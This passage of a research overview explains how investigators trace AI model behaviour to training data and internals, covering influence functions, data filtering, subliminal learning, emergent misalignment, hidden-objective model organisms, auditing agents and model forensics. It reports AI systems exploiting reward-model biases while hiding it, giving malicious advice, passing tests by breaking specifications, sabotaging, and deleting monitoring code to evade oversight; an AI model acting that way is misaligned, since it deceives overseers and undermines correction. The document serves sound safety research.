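A model with a single weight shows why this estimate is only approximate. Suppose the error on an example *x* is ½(*θ* − *x*)², where *θ* is the weight. Training on the examples 1, 2 and 6 then sets the weight to their average, 3. The slope of the error on the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and *H* is 1, so the influence of the 6 on the weight is 3. Each example counts for a third of the average, so adding a second 6 means setting *ε* to one third. The predicted weight is 3 + 3 × ⅓ = 4, but the average of 1, 2, 6 and 6 is 3.75. The prediction is slightly wrong because the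 formula extends a straight line from the current weight, while the true path curves. The estimate is more accurate when each example is a tiny part of the data, as it is in pretraining.

For a language model, a larger source of error is that training rarely reaches a minimum of the loss, so *H* may have no usable inverse. The variants that keep the weights and the model's other predictions near their current values use *G* + *λI* instead of *H*. *G* is a related measure of curvature that is never negative, and *λI* adds a small positive amount *λ* in every direction, so the sum always has an inverse.

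The matrix is also too large to compute in full. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. The usual shortcut ignores interactions between layers and, within each layer, treats the incoming activations as independent of the error signals passed back during training. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with 34 million. A refinement called EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature in each direction. An influence score depends on all of these steps, though none of them is unreasonable.

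### Where answers to reasoning and factual questions come from

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest in the world, and solved 40 simple maths problems, writing out its steps. The maths problems covered arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, slopes of lines and linear equations. For every question, the researchers ranked the same 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the model's answer.

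For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, the answer appeared there for only two questions with the smaller model and none with the larger. Ruis and colleagues did find answers to individual steps in lower-ranked documents for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample.

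The documents that did rank highly often showed how to do the problem. For all 20 slope questions with the larger model, and 16 of the 20 with the smaller one, the top 100 documents included one that gave the method as a formula or code. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Most of the factual questions showed no such pattern.

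A JavaScript function for calculating slopes can influence a model's answer to a slope problem without containing that answer. The model may have learned the method from the function, but saying that the answer "came from" this document wrongly suggests that the number was in it too. The phrase is more accurate for factual questions, although the same fact usually appears in many documents and the model might have learned it from any of them.

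Another possible explanation is that the models retrieved their mathematical answers from documents outside the 5 million sampled, which are only a small part of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the influential documents were plainly relevant and the answers in the sample had little influence. That seems right for sums as easy as 7 − 4. But some of the similarity between questions came from the format of the written steps. The analysis also left out the attention parts of the network and all of the fine-tuning data, even though fine-tuned models wrote the answers.

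These are also 2024 results about very easy mathematics, and a ranking of pretraining documents would miss whatever a model learned through reinforcement learning.

Influence also depends less on shared wording as models grow. In one of Anthropic's 2023 examples, a model said it didn't want to be shut down. For a version with 810 million weights, the most influential texts shared phrases such as "continue existing" but were otherwise irrelevant. For the version with 52 billion, they were about survival instincts and AIs with humanlike emotions. When the researchers translated the same exchange into Korean or Turkish, English texts influenced it more in the larger models than in the smaller ones. A search for matching words would have missed these texts.

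### Whether the influence scores can be trusted

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports poor results in most of the settings it tested, but Ruis and colleagues found some evidence in favour of influence functions. When they removed the documents with the highest influence scores from a 7-billion-weight model's fine-tuning data and retrained the model, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. This supports using the scores to identify a group of documents that matters, at least in fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that any one document's score is accurate.

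More recent tests also retrain models, which is practical only for small ones. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three versions of the method on grammar and factual knowledge, using models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property in question. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) trained 270 models with different groups of texts removed, and cautions that scores can pass this kind of check without predicting how large the effect of removal will be.

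A method that scores each training document by the effect of removing it may overlook redundancy. Suppose 50 documents give the year in which a library opened. Removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each might have a very low score, even though the model would not know the year if all 50 were removed. The model could therefore have learned the fact entirely from documents with low individual scores. The remedy is to treat a high or low score as a hypothesis and test it by changing a whole group of documents and retraining the model.

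### Tracing an attention head to its training data

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) did this for parts of a network rather than for its answers. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some become induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more probable as the next word.

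Chen and colleagues changed the influence formula by replacing *M* with a measure of how well the head does this job and by counting only the head's weights. They then scored every training example from the period when induction heads emerge, in four models with 14 million to 160 million weights. The highest-scoring examples were very repetitive text, such as LaTeX and XML code, tables of data and strings of meaningless characters.

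To check the scores, they retrained the models with the same settings and data order. Leaving out the high-scoring examples, which made up at most 10 per cent of the total, made the heads emerge later or weakened them for a time. Duplicating those examples made the heads emerge sooner. Leaving out or duplicating the same number of random examples had no such effect. These results are much better evidence of the examples' influence than a ranking alone.

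But models with and without the high-scoring examples eventually developed induction heads to similar levels, and the heads kept developing even when Chen and colleagues masked 95 per cent of the examples in part of the training period. Repetition is common in text, so a model has many chances to learn from it. The experiment shows that certain examples affected when the heads appeared. It would be wrong to say that the heads came from those examples, if that means the model would not have developed them otherwise.

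The same changes to the data also affected in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. This ability emerged earlier or later along with the induction heads. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the heads contribute to it. However, repetitive text might improve both separately, and they acknowledge that a hidden common cause is possible. They also applied the scores to models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, but retraining these models was too expensive, so their scores remain unchecked.

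Tracing a broad behaviour to training data is harder than tracing an attention head with a known function. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tried to do this for refusals in a model with 3 billion weights. They approximated the model's refusals with a simple formula based on 75 sparse-autoencoder features, then estimated how each of 200 fine-tuning examples would change the formula. The formula's predictions of whether the model would refuse were right for 67.3 per cent of harmful prompts, while always predicting the more common outcome would have been right for 62.6 per cent. Because the approximation is rough, an example's effect on the formula may differ considerably from its effect on the model.

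### Models that never saw the material

The best evidence that a gap in the data leaves a gap in the model comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Its models trained on filtered text, which have 6.9 billion weights, resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. Much of that must have been harmless biology. For comparison, the researchers trained an otherwise similar model on the unfiltered text.

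The standard test of the filtered models' knowledge is a set of multiple-choice questions, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of them right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate version of the test, they never showed the model the options together and instead compared the probability it assigned to each. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

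A low score alone doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge being tested, because the model might be withholding it or unable to access it. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous material. The circuit-broken models initially scored about as low as the filtered ones. The researchers then trained both kinds on ordinary Wikipedia articles, and the circuit-broken models quickly recovered their knowledge of biological threats. The articles are very unlikely to have taught them this, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the models. The filtered models' scores did not improve after the same training.

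The filtered models could still use the information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. They lacked the facts but could still read a scientific text and answer questions about it. Whether they can answer questions about biological threats therefore depends on what the prompt contains, and a model with a search tool could look up much of what the filter removed.

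Filtering seems to work less well against propensities. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful material, and found that they weren't consistently harder to retrain into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. They speculate that this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge. This is plausible, because a model can learn to insult people without having read any particular insult, but it is unlikely to guess which mutations let a virus spread through the air.

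### Facts that no document states

A fact can survive the filtering of training documents if the remaining documents imply it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) showed that models can sometimes infer such a fact. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and an unnamed one, identified only by a code. The model could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer other questions about it, although no document linked the code to Paris.

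In a sense, the documents together contained the information needed to identify the city. One distance places a city on a circle, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third settles which is right. But a person reading the documents one at a time would find nothing about Paris in any of them, and a filter that looked for statements of the fact would let them all through. The model also inferred the city without writing out any reasoning, so a monitor had no visible step at which to notice the inference.

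Treutlein and colleagues found that models' ability to work out missing facts was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated facts. This helps explain why O'Brien and colleagues' model didn't recover what their filter had removed. The model was fairly small, and the filter removed a whole subject rather than particular statements, which left little to work from. A larger model trained on the same filtered text might work out more of what was missing, so their result shouldn't be applied to larger models without new tests.

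### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a stranger exception, which they call subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence with an obvious connection to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became fonder of owls. Harmful traits also passed to the student this way, and someone reading the numbers would have had no reason to expect either result.

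The effect depends on the two models starting from the same network. Cloud and colleagues did not find it when the teacher and student came from different base models. They also gave a mathematical explanation, and a simple version of it runs as follows. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the student whose weights have shifted by a small amount Δ, which is what gave it the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how the output changes with each weight. One small step of training the student to match the teacher, with squared error as the loss, shifts the student's weights by a small multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The part of this shift that points in the direction of Δ is proportional to

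Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖²

which is a square and so can't be negative. Whatever the input is about, the step moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, leaves it no further away. Some of the teacher's trait can come along with the numbers.

The argument fails if the student started as a different network. Its weights then don't correspond to the teacher's, so a shift that makes it better at imitating the numbers has no particular connection with owls. The numbers therefore pass on the owl preference only to a model built in nearly the same way as the one that wrote them.

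Reading the training data may not be enough. Investigators also need to know where it came from, and in particular whether a related model wrote any of it. Ordinary training on narrow material can also change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the texts.

### When absence from the data is good evidence

Absence can still be useful evidence despite these exceptions. Suppose someone picks a random 12-character password after a model's training has ended, and never puts it in a prompt or anywhere the model could search. The model can't have learned the password, because its training data couldn't have contained or implied it, and the chance of guessing it is negligible.

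Absence from the training data is usually weaker evidence than this, because the rest of the data offers some help. Nearly all sums of twenty-digit numbers are absent from any corpus, but that is no reason to think a model can't do them, since the sums that are present may be enough to teach it a method. The outcome of an unpublished experiment is somewhere in between. A model might predict it from similar experiments, and the more routine the experiment, the weaker the evidence from its absence.

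Evidence that something is absent from the training data also depends on how the investigator checked. An exact search misses reworded and translated text. Ruis and colleagues cite earlier work in which reworded benchmark questions escaped this kind of search and still affected models' scores. A broad filter applied before training gives much stronger evidence, particularly if it removes too much. Even then, the filter has to cover fine-tuning data as well as pretraining data, and the investigator has to consider what the model's rewards could have taught it.

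The absence of a topic from training data is most useful for explaining a failure that testers have already seen. If a model fails every question about a virus, it may lack the knowledge, or it may be refusing in a way that looks like ignorance. Ignorance would be unlikely if the training data contained many papers on the virus. If a broad filter removed those papers, and brief further training on other subjects doesn't lead the model to answer correctly, ignorance is much more likely than refusal.

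## Investigations that combined all three kinds of evidence

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each described tracing an odd habit in one of their own models to the model's training. Developers are well placed to do this because they can examine their models' outputs, internals and training data.

### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model in February, describes a case where the model replied in Russian to someone in distress who had written, in English, that their mother was asleep in the next room and that they were drinking vodka at three in the morning.

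The transcripts showed what the model was doing but not why. It might have been reacting to the word "vodka" or to the way the message was written. Anthropic's researchers therefore examined its activations, using a copy of the model that they had trained to describe activations in words. The description at the word "next" already mentioned Russian, and the one at "sitting" described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. A sparse-autoencoder feature for Russia also became active at "next".

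Both words come before "vodka" in the message. A language model's activation at one word can't depend on later words, so "vodka" can't be what first made the model represent Russian.

The researchers then examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the new language well before the model began writing in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. If the descriptions had named foreign languages at random, the wrong ones should have appeared about as often as the right one.

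In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported a behavioural test of the same example. They changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. This fits the internal evidence. It also makes it unlikely that the model represented Russian weakly from the start but still needed the word "vodka" to reply in Russian, a possibility the internal evidence left open.

These findings led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some prompts in the fine-tuning data had been translated into English while their replies were left in the original language, and they later found examples. If a prompt was translated from Russian and its reply is still in Russian, a model training on the pair can predict the reply better if it infers the prompt's original language from the English. After enough such pairs, it might learn to detect traces of translation and reply in the language they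 suggest.

This is good evidence for their explanation because the explanation predicted a specific and rather strange fault before anyone had found it. If the researchers had started by searching the data for Russian, they would probably have found a lot of harmless text and had little reason to pick out the faulty pairs.

Anthropic's shorter account says that this data caused the switching. That is probably true, but neither account reports training a model without the mismatched pairs, or adding them to the training of a model that didn't switch. Either would be a much more direct test. The accounts also don't report removing the representation of Russian to see whether the model went back to English.

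The model switched languages in all five transcripts, so they also don't show whether it guesses the writer's native language in conversations that it answers in English. If it often does, the guess alone doesn't explain the switch, and something else must determine when the model acts on it. Running the same analysis on ordinary replies to similar prompts would help settle this.

### The goblins

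OpenAI investigated a habit that was easier to measure because it consisted of using particular words. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The model was using these words in metaphors. OpenAI was not very concerned until GPT-5.4 used them even more often.

The next clue came from logs of real use. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options, "Nerdy", came with a prompt that asked for playful language. This setting produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common with the setting as without it:

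(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The prompt explained some of the difference, but not why goblins were becoming more common from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore examined the rewards used in training by comparing outputs, with and without creature words, that the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creature words higher.

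Comparing outputs for the same task rules out one explanation, that some tasks both call for goblins and tend to earn high rewards. It doesn't show that the reward favoured the word itself, because the outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI could check this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in an otherwise identical output and scoring it again, but it doesn't report doing so. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, which suggests that the reward favoured a style more than any one word.

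OpenAI also had to explain why goblins appeared when the Nerdy setting was off, since the reward applied only when it was on. It tracked mentions in both conditions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion, though from a much lower starting point when the setting was off. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other replies. It also describes a feedback loop, in which replies that show the habit go into the fine-tuning data and make the model more likely to repeat it. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins.

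Mentions of the creatures fell when OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4, so the personality's prompt can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, which is consistent with the habit already being in the training data. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the data. OpenAI's account includes no results for a model trained after these changes, and because OpenAI made both changes, such a model wouldn't show how much each contributed.

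OpenAI reports no analysis of the model's internals, and I don't think its main conclusion needed any. A program could count the habit in the outputs, and OpenAI could study the reward directly by seeing how it scored different texts. The language-switching case was harder because the model's apparent guess about the writer didn't show in the text until the reply began.

Internal analysis might still have helped find what else had spread. If the Nerdy training had strengthened a feature for a whimsical character, and that feature was now active in ordinary conversations, other traits of the character might have spread along with the goblins without anyone thinking to count them.

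### From insecure code to general malice

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that narrow training can give a model broader and much worse traits, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and at times advocated enslaving humans.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the result and extended it to wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on the wrong answers but not after training on correct answers about the same subjects. For example, when a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

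This training-data evidence is stronger than in the other two cases because the researchers changed the data and saw the behaviour change. It shows that the wrong answers caused the misalignment, but it doesn't explain why training on wrong advice about cars would lead a model to suggest bank robbery.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after the fine-tuning, and chose 1,000 candidates by how much their activation had risen. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate, and kept the ten that most increased misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. Steering with the strongest of these made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction suppressed their misalignment.

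Wang and colleagues then looked for texts that activated this feature. In web text, it was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. In chat logs, it was active on prompts that try to get round a model's rules by asking it to play a character who has none. They called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

One proposed explanation is that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Insecure code is more likely to come from a bad character than from a good one, so strengthening the bad character helps the model predict the answers in the fine-tuning data. This also changes what the model says about subjects unrelated to code, such as robbing banks.

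Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for giving wrong answers. Its reasoning then sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. A reward is only a number and contains far less information than a written example of bad advice, so the researchers take the success of this training as behavioural evidence that the model already had some representation of the persona.

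The internal evidence also showed a problem at a lower proportion of bad data than the behavioural evidence did. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, misaligned answers appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active at 5 per cent, when the models still scored zero for misalignment. However, the researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already studied badly misaligned models. An investigator who didn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect would have found it much harder to choose that feature.

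The effect was also easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. Training it on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, but left it more likely to write insecure code than training on secure code did. The health advice may have suppressed the broad effect without undoing as much of the original training.

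### Looking for the character in web text

The idea that the character comes from pretraining has less support than the rest of the explanation. Wang and colleagues interpreted the feature with public datasets, not the data they had used to train the sparse autoencoder. A text can also activate a feature that the model learned from other texts.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models, with 7 to 27 billion weights, on subtly harmful advice. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that had become more active, chose candidates whose descriptions seemed relevant, such as manipulation or sarcasm, and steered the models with them. About a fifth of the candidates induced misalignment. The strongest made 62 per cent of one model's answers misaligned, compared with a maximum of 35 per cent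 after harmful fine-tuning. Features chosen at random from those that had shifted most almost never induced misalignment.

The features that produced misalignment most strongly were not always the best ones for removing it. In two of the models, steering against the top feature failed to repair the fine-tuned versions across all three subjects. A feature can therefore be enough to produce a behaviour even when fine-tuning produced that behaviour in another way. So a 62 per cent misalignment rate from steering doesn't prove that the feature explains the 35 per cent rate from fine-tuning.

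Vetter and colleagues next took a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and abuse, and mocking opinion pieces on many subjects. When the researchers fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 documents for one of its features, the feature became more active in 21 of the 23 cases, but the models did not become reliably misaligned.

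The raw documents may have failed because they didn't look like answers to questions. The researchers therefore selected suitable documents for three of the features, had a model write a matching prompt for each document, and removed leftover web formatting while keeping the original content and tone. After training on these pairs, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 per cent, and about a third of the answers in that case were incoherent.

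Vetter and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these made 10.4 per cent of answers from Gemma 3 27B misaligned, with fewer than 10 per cent incoherent. A comparison set based on random documents gave 4.0 per cent misaligned answers. The subject of the documents therefore mattered, but so did the way the material was presented. They couldn't tell whether what mattered was the question-and-answer structure or the language model's phrasing. Having people write questions and answers with the same content could help to separate the two.

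None of this establishes that stories about villains created the persona features. The four models' pretraining data isn't public, so the million documents were only a substitute for it. Fine-tuning a finished model on the documents also tests only whether they can bring out a character the model already represents. Testing whether such texts taught the model that character would require pretraining models with and without them, which was beyond Vetter and colleagues' budget.

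### A model with a hidden objective

Nobody knows the full explanation in these cases, so nobody can score the investigators' findings against it. Researchers therefore also test their methods on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait. Marks and colleagues (2025) made one from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models are networks that judge answers in place of people during training.

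The model first trained on text that included made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. These included a preference for chocolate in recipes and, more harmfully, a bias against advice to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

The other five biases tested whether the model had learned more than 47 separate habits, which would have given it no reason to act on those five. Marks and colleagues report that it did act on biases it had not been trained to exploit, which is good evidence that it had learned something more general.

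They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what it had been trained to do. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and failed. This suggests that deeper access helps, but only one team lacked that access, so the result could also reflect the people involved. The comparison also can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, since the three successful teams had both.

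### Automated audits of the same model

A language model can repeat an audit many more times than a team of people can, which makes it easier to measure how much each tool helps. In 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an automated agent using conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the same puzzle 13 per cent of the time. The agent often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

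Some improvement is to be expected from repetition. If each run has an independent 13 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is

1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50

Someone still has to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones, and agents that share preconceptions will tend to fail in the same cases.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a new set of audits in 2026, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the original experiment. To succeed, the investigator had to establish that the audited model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented biases in reward models. Noticing a behaviour, such as the model's habit of adding chocolate, wasn't enough. Two of the researchers marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions to match their judgements, and another model then graded the reports.

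The agents' success depended on which training data they could search and on whether they had a natural language autoencoder, which produces sentences describing activations. The percentages in the table come from Anthropic's shorter account, and the comparisons come from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

| Training data available to search | Without the natural language autoencoder | With it |
|---|---|---|
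| None | Under 3 per cent succeeded | 12 to 15 per cent succeeded |
| Pretraining data only | Search alone worked well | No benefit |
| Pretraining and post-training data | Worse than with pretraining data only | Better than without it |

Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable improvement in any of these conditions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their autoencoder on generic text that didn't include the invented documents. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented reward-model bias, the idea connecting them. In the 2025 audits, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's training data and failed with one trained without the invented documents.

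A sparse autoencoder learns features for ideas that appear often enough in its training text, so an unusual idea may get no feature. Including the incriminating documents in that text solves this problem, but the autoencoder may then work mainly as a complicated way of searching those documents, which is little help to an investigator who doesn't have them.

The natural language autoencoder was also trained only on generic text, yet its descriptions sometimes mentioned the invented Oxford study. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the descriptions of the model's activations, which referred to this as a known reward-model bias. The autoencoder mainly helped agents connect the odd habits they had found. It didn't help them find significantly more.

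The claim that the agents succeeded without training data needs some qualification, because the natural language autoencoder began as a copy of the model under investigation, and its weights already contained information about the invented study. This is a legitimate advantage, since an investigator with the weights of a real model could also start from a copy. But it is harder to tell whether a description came from the activation or from information already in the copy's weights.

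Knowing which layer to use was a less realistic advantage. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through, the results often included particular biases but never the idea connecting them. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose, and might have to train several autoencoders to find out. Even with the right layer, about six runs in seven failed.

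### When more data made the search harder

Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than those that could search all the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to the agents' expectations. Agents with all the training data seemed to assume that misbehaviour came from post-training, so they mostly searched the post-training data. Those with only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once.

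The assumption had some basis, because post-training had taught the model to act on the biases, as it had taught OpenAI's models to mention goblins. But the documents that explained why the habits belonged together were in the pretraining data. The agents might have done better if the researchers had assigned some to each stage of training and compared their findings.

The search was also easy because Marks and colleagues had written documents that stated the connecting idea outright, so an agent could find it by guessing the right phrase. This may not be true of real models, where an undesirable trait could come from rewards, from many texts that each contribute a little, or from another model's outputs that have no obvious connection to the trait. A text search might then find nothing, and reading the model's internals would be more useful than it was in this condition.

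### How realistic the test models are

A success rate on one model organism also depends heavily on how its designers hid the trait. *AuditBench* (2026) addresses this with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, so a tool tested on only one kind could seem better or worse than it is.

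*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a person working with an automated agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The harmless models are an important control, because an auditor who suspected every model would also have caught all three saboteurs. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal their behaviour, so the result is encouraging for detecting open sabotage but gives little evidence of whether an audit would catch a model that hides it.

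A further difficulty is that training on a narrow subject can leave unusually obvious signs inside a model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms, including models with false beliefs about baking cakes, emergently misaligned models, and one that had learned to love cats from sequences of numbers. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and calculated the average difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

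*δ* = average of (*h* after fine-tuning − *h* before fine-tuning)

The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but the differences revealed its subject. When the researchers added the cake model's difference to its activations and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began writing about how to bake a cake. An automated investigator with these results, and up to five chances to question the models, identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91 per cent of the model organisms. An investigator that could only question the models did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 chances.

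Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes whatever the text. To test this, they restored the original model's values along the direction of the difference between the original and fine-tuned models. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse, and in two of the three models they tested, predictions on ordinary text got better.

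Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of unrelated and relevant text, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject. In some cases the mixture also made the model less likely to absorb the false facts, so a more realistic model organism may also have a weaker trait. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left few or no traces that the method could detect.

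This warning applies most directly to emergent misalignment, since Minder and colleagues tested six such models. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their case was relatively easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and were comparing a model before and after a short period of narrow training. These limits don't affect the finding that steering with the toxic persona feature changes GPT-4o's answers, but they make it doubtful that an investigator could find an unknown trait as easily after months of varied training.

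The language-switching case is somewhat reassuring, because nobody planted the fault and investigators could still read its internal signs. But it is only one case, and companies have more reason to publish investigations that found a cause than those that didn't, so we can't estimate from published successes how often the same methods fail on accidental faults.

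## Deciding why a model acted as it did

When a coding agent deletes the code that monitors it, the company running it needs to know why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay about investigating such incidents, points out that the right response depends on the reason. If the agent was trying to speed up the program and misunderstood what the monitoring code was for, it should be enough to add a filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them. But if it was trying to escape oversight, it would look for a way round the filter.

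The agent might also have taken the situation for a puzzle or fiction and played the role that seemed to fit. Or training might have given it a mechanical habit of deleting slow code, much as badly paired training data gave Claude Opus 4.6 a habit of replying in Russian.

The essay counts a harmful act as misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if it didn't. Role-play is hard to classify this way. A model that thinks nothing is at stake may delete monitoring code without believing it is violating anyone's intent, even though the deletion is real.

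### Why a motive is harder to establish than a capability

Solving a hundred new problems shows that a model can solve problems of that kind, whatever its reason for trying. If the agent deleted monitoring code a hundred times, that would show that it tends to do so, but not why, because all the explanations above predict the deletions. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK AI Security Institute, contrasts tests of what models can do with tests of whether they will misbehave. Why they misbehave is a further question, and there are no known correct answers to check an explanation against.

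A claim about a motive still makes predictions. If a model does something for a reason *R*, then removing *R* and keeping everything else the same should make the act less common:

effect of *R* = (rate of the act with *R* present) − (rate with *R* removed)

An effect near zero is evidence against the claim, unless the model had a second reason that was enough on its own to produce the behaviour. The essay defines motives as simple factors that help explain behaviour across many contexts, which doesn't require the model to have feelings. A good claim about a motive should therefore also predict what the model will do in untested situations.

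A model's other actions in the same episode can also help explain why it acted as it did. In an experiment in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a test contradicted the specification that coding agents had to follow. Gemini 3.6 Flash broke the specification to pass the test in all 120 episodes, and Kimi K3 did so in 83. But in 70 of those 83, Kimi explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test, which is hard to reconcile with an intent to deceive.

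The experiment also included a "guardian" cue, named after the criminology term for someone whose presence discourages an offence. The cue reduced the number of episodes with violations from 57 to 26 out of 60 for Kimi and had no effect for Gemini. Kimi may have been avoiding getting caught, or the cue may have reminded it that the specification mattered. The researchers added both models after registering their plan, so these results are exploratory.

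### Reading the reasoning, then changing the situation

*Model Incrimination* sets out a two-step method for such cases, which researchers now call model forensics. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and list the explanations it suggests. They treat these only as hypotheses, because the chain of thought may be misleading. They then alter the prompt or the environment in ways that should affect the act under one explanation but not another. Since nobody knows the true reason for the act, the method relies on agreement between independent experiments.

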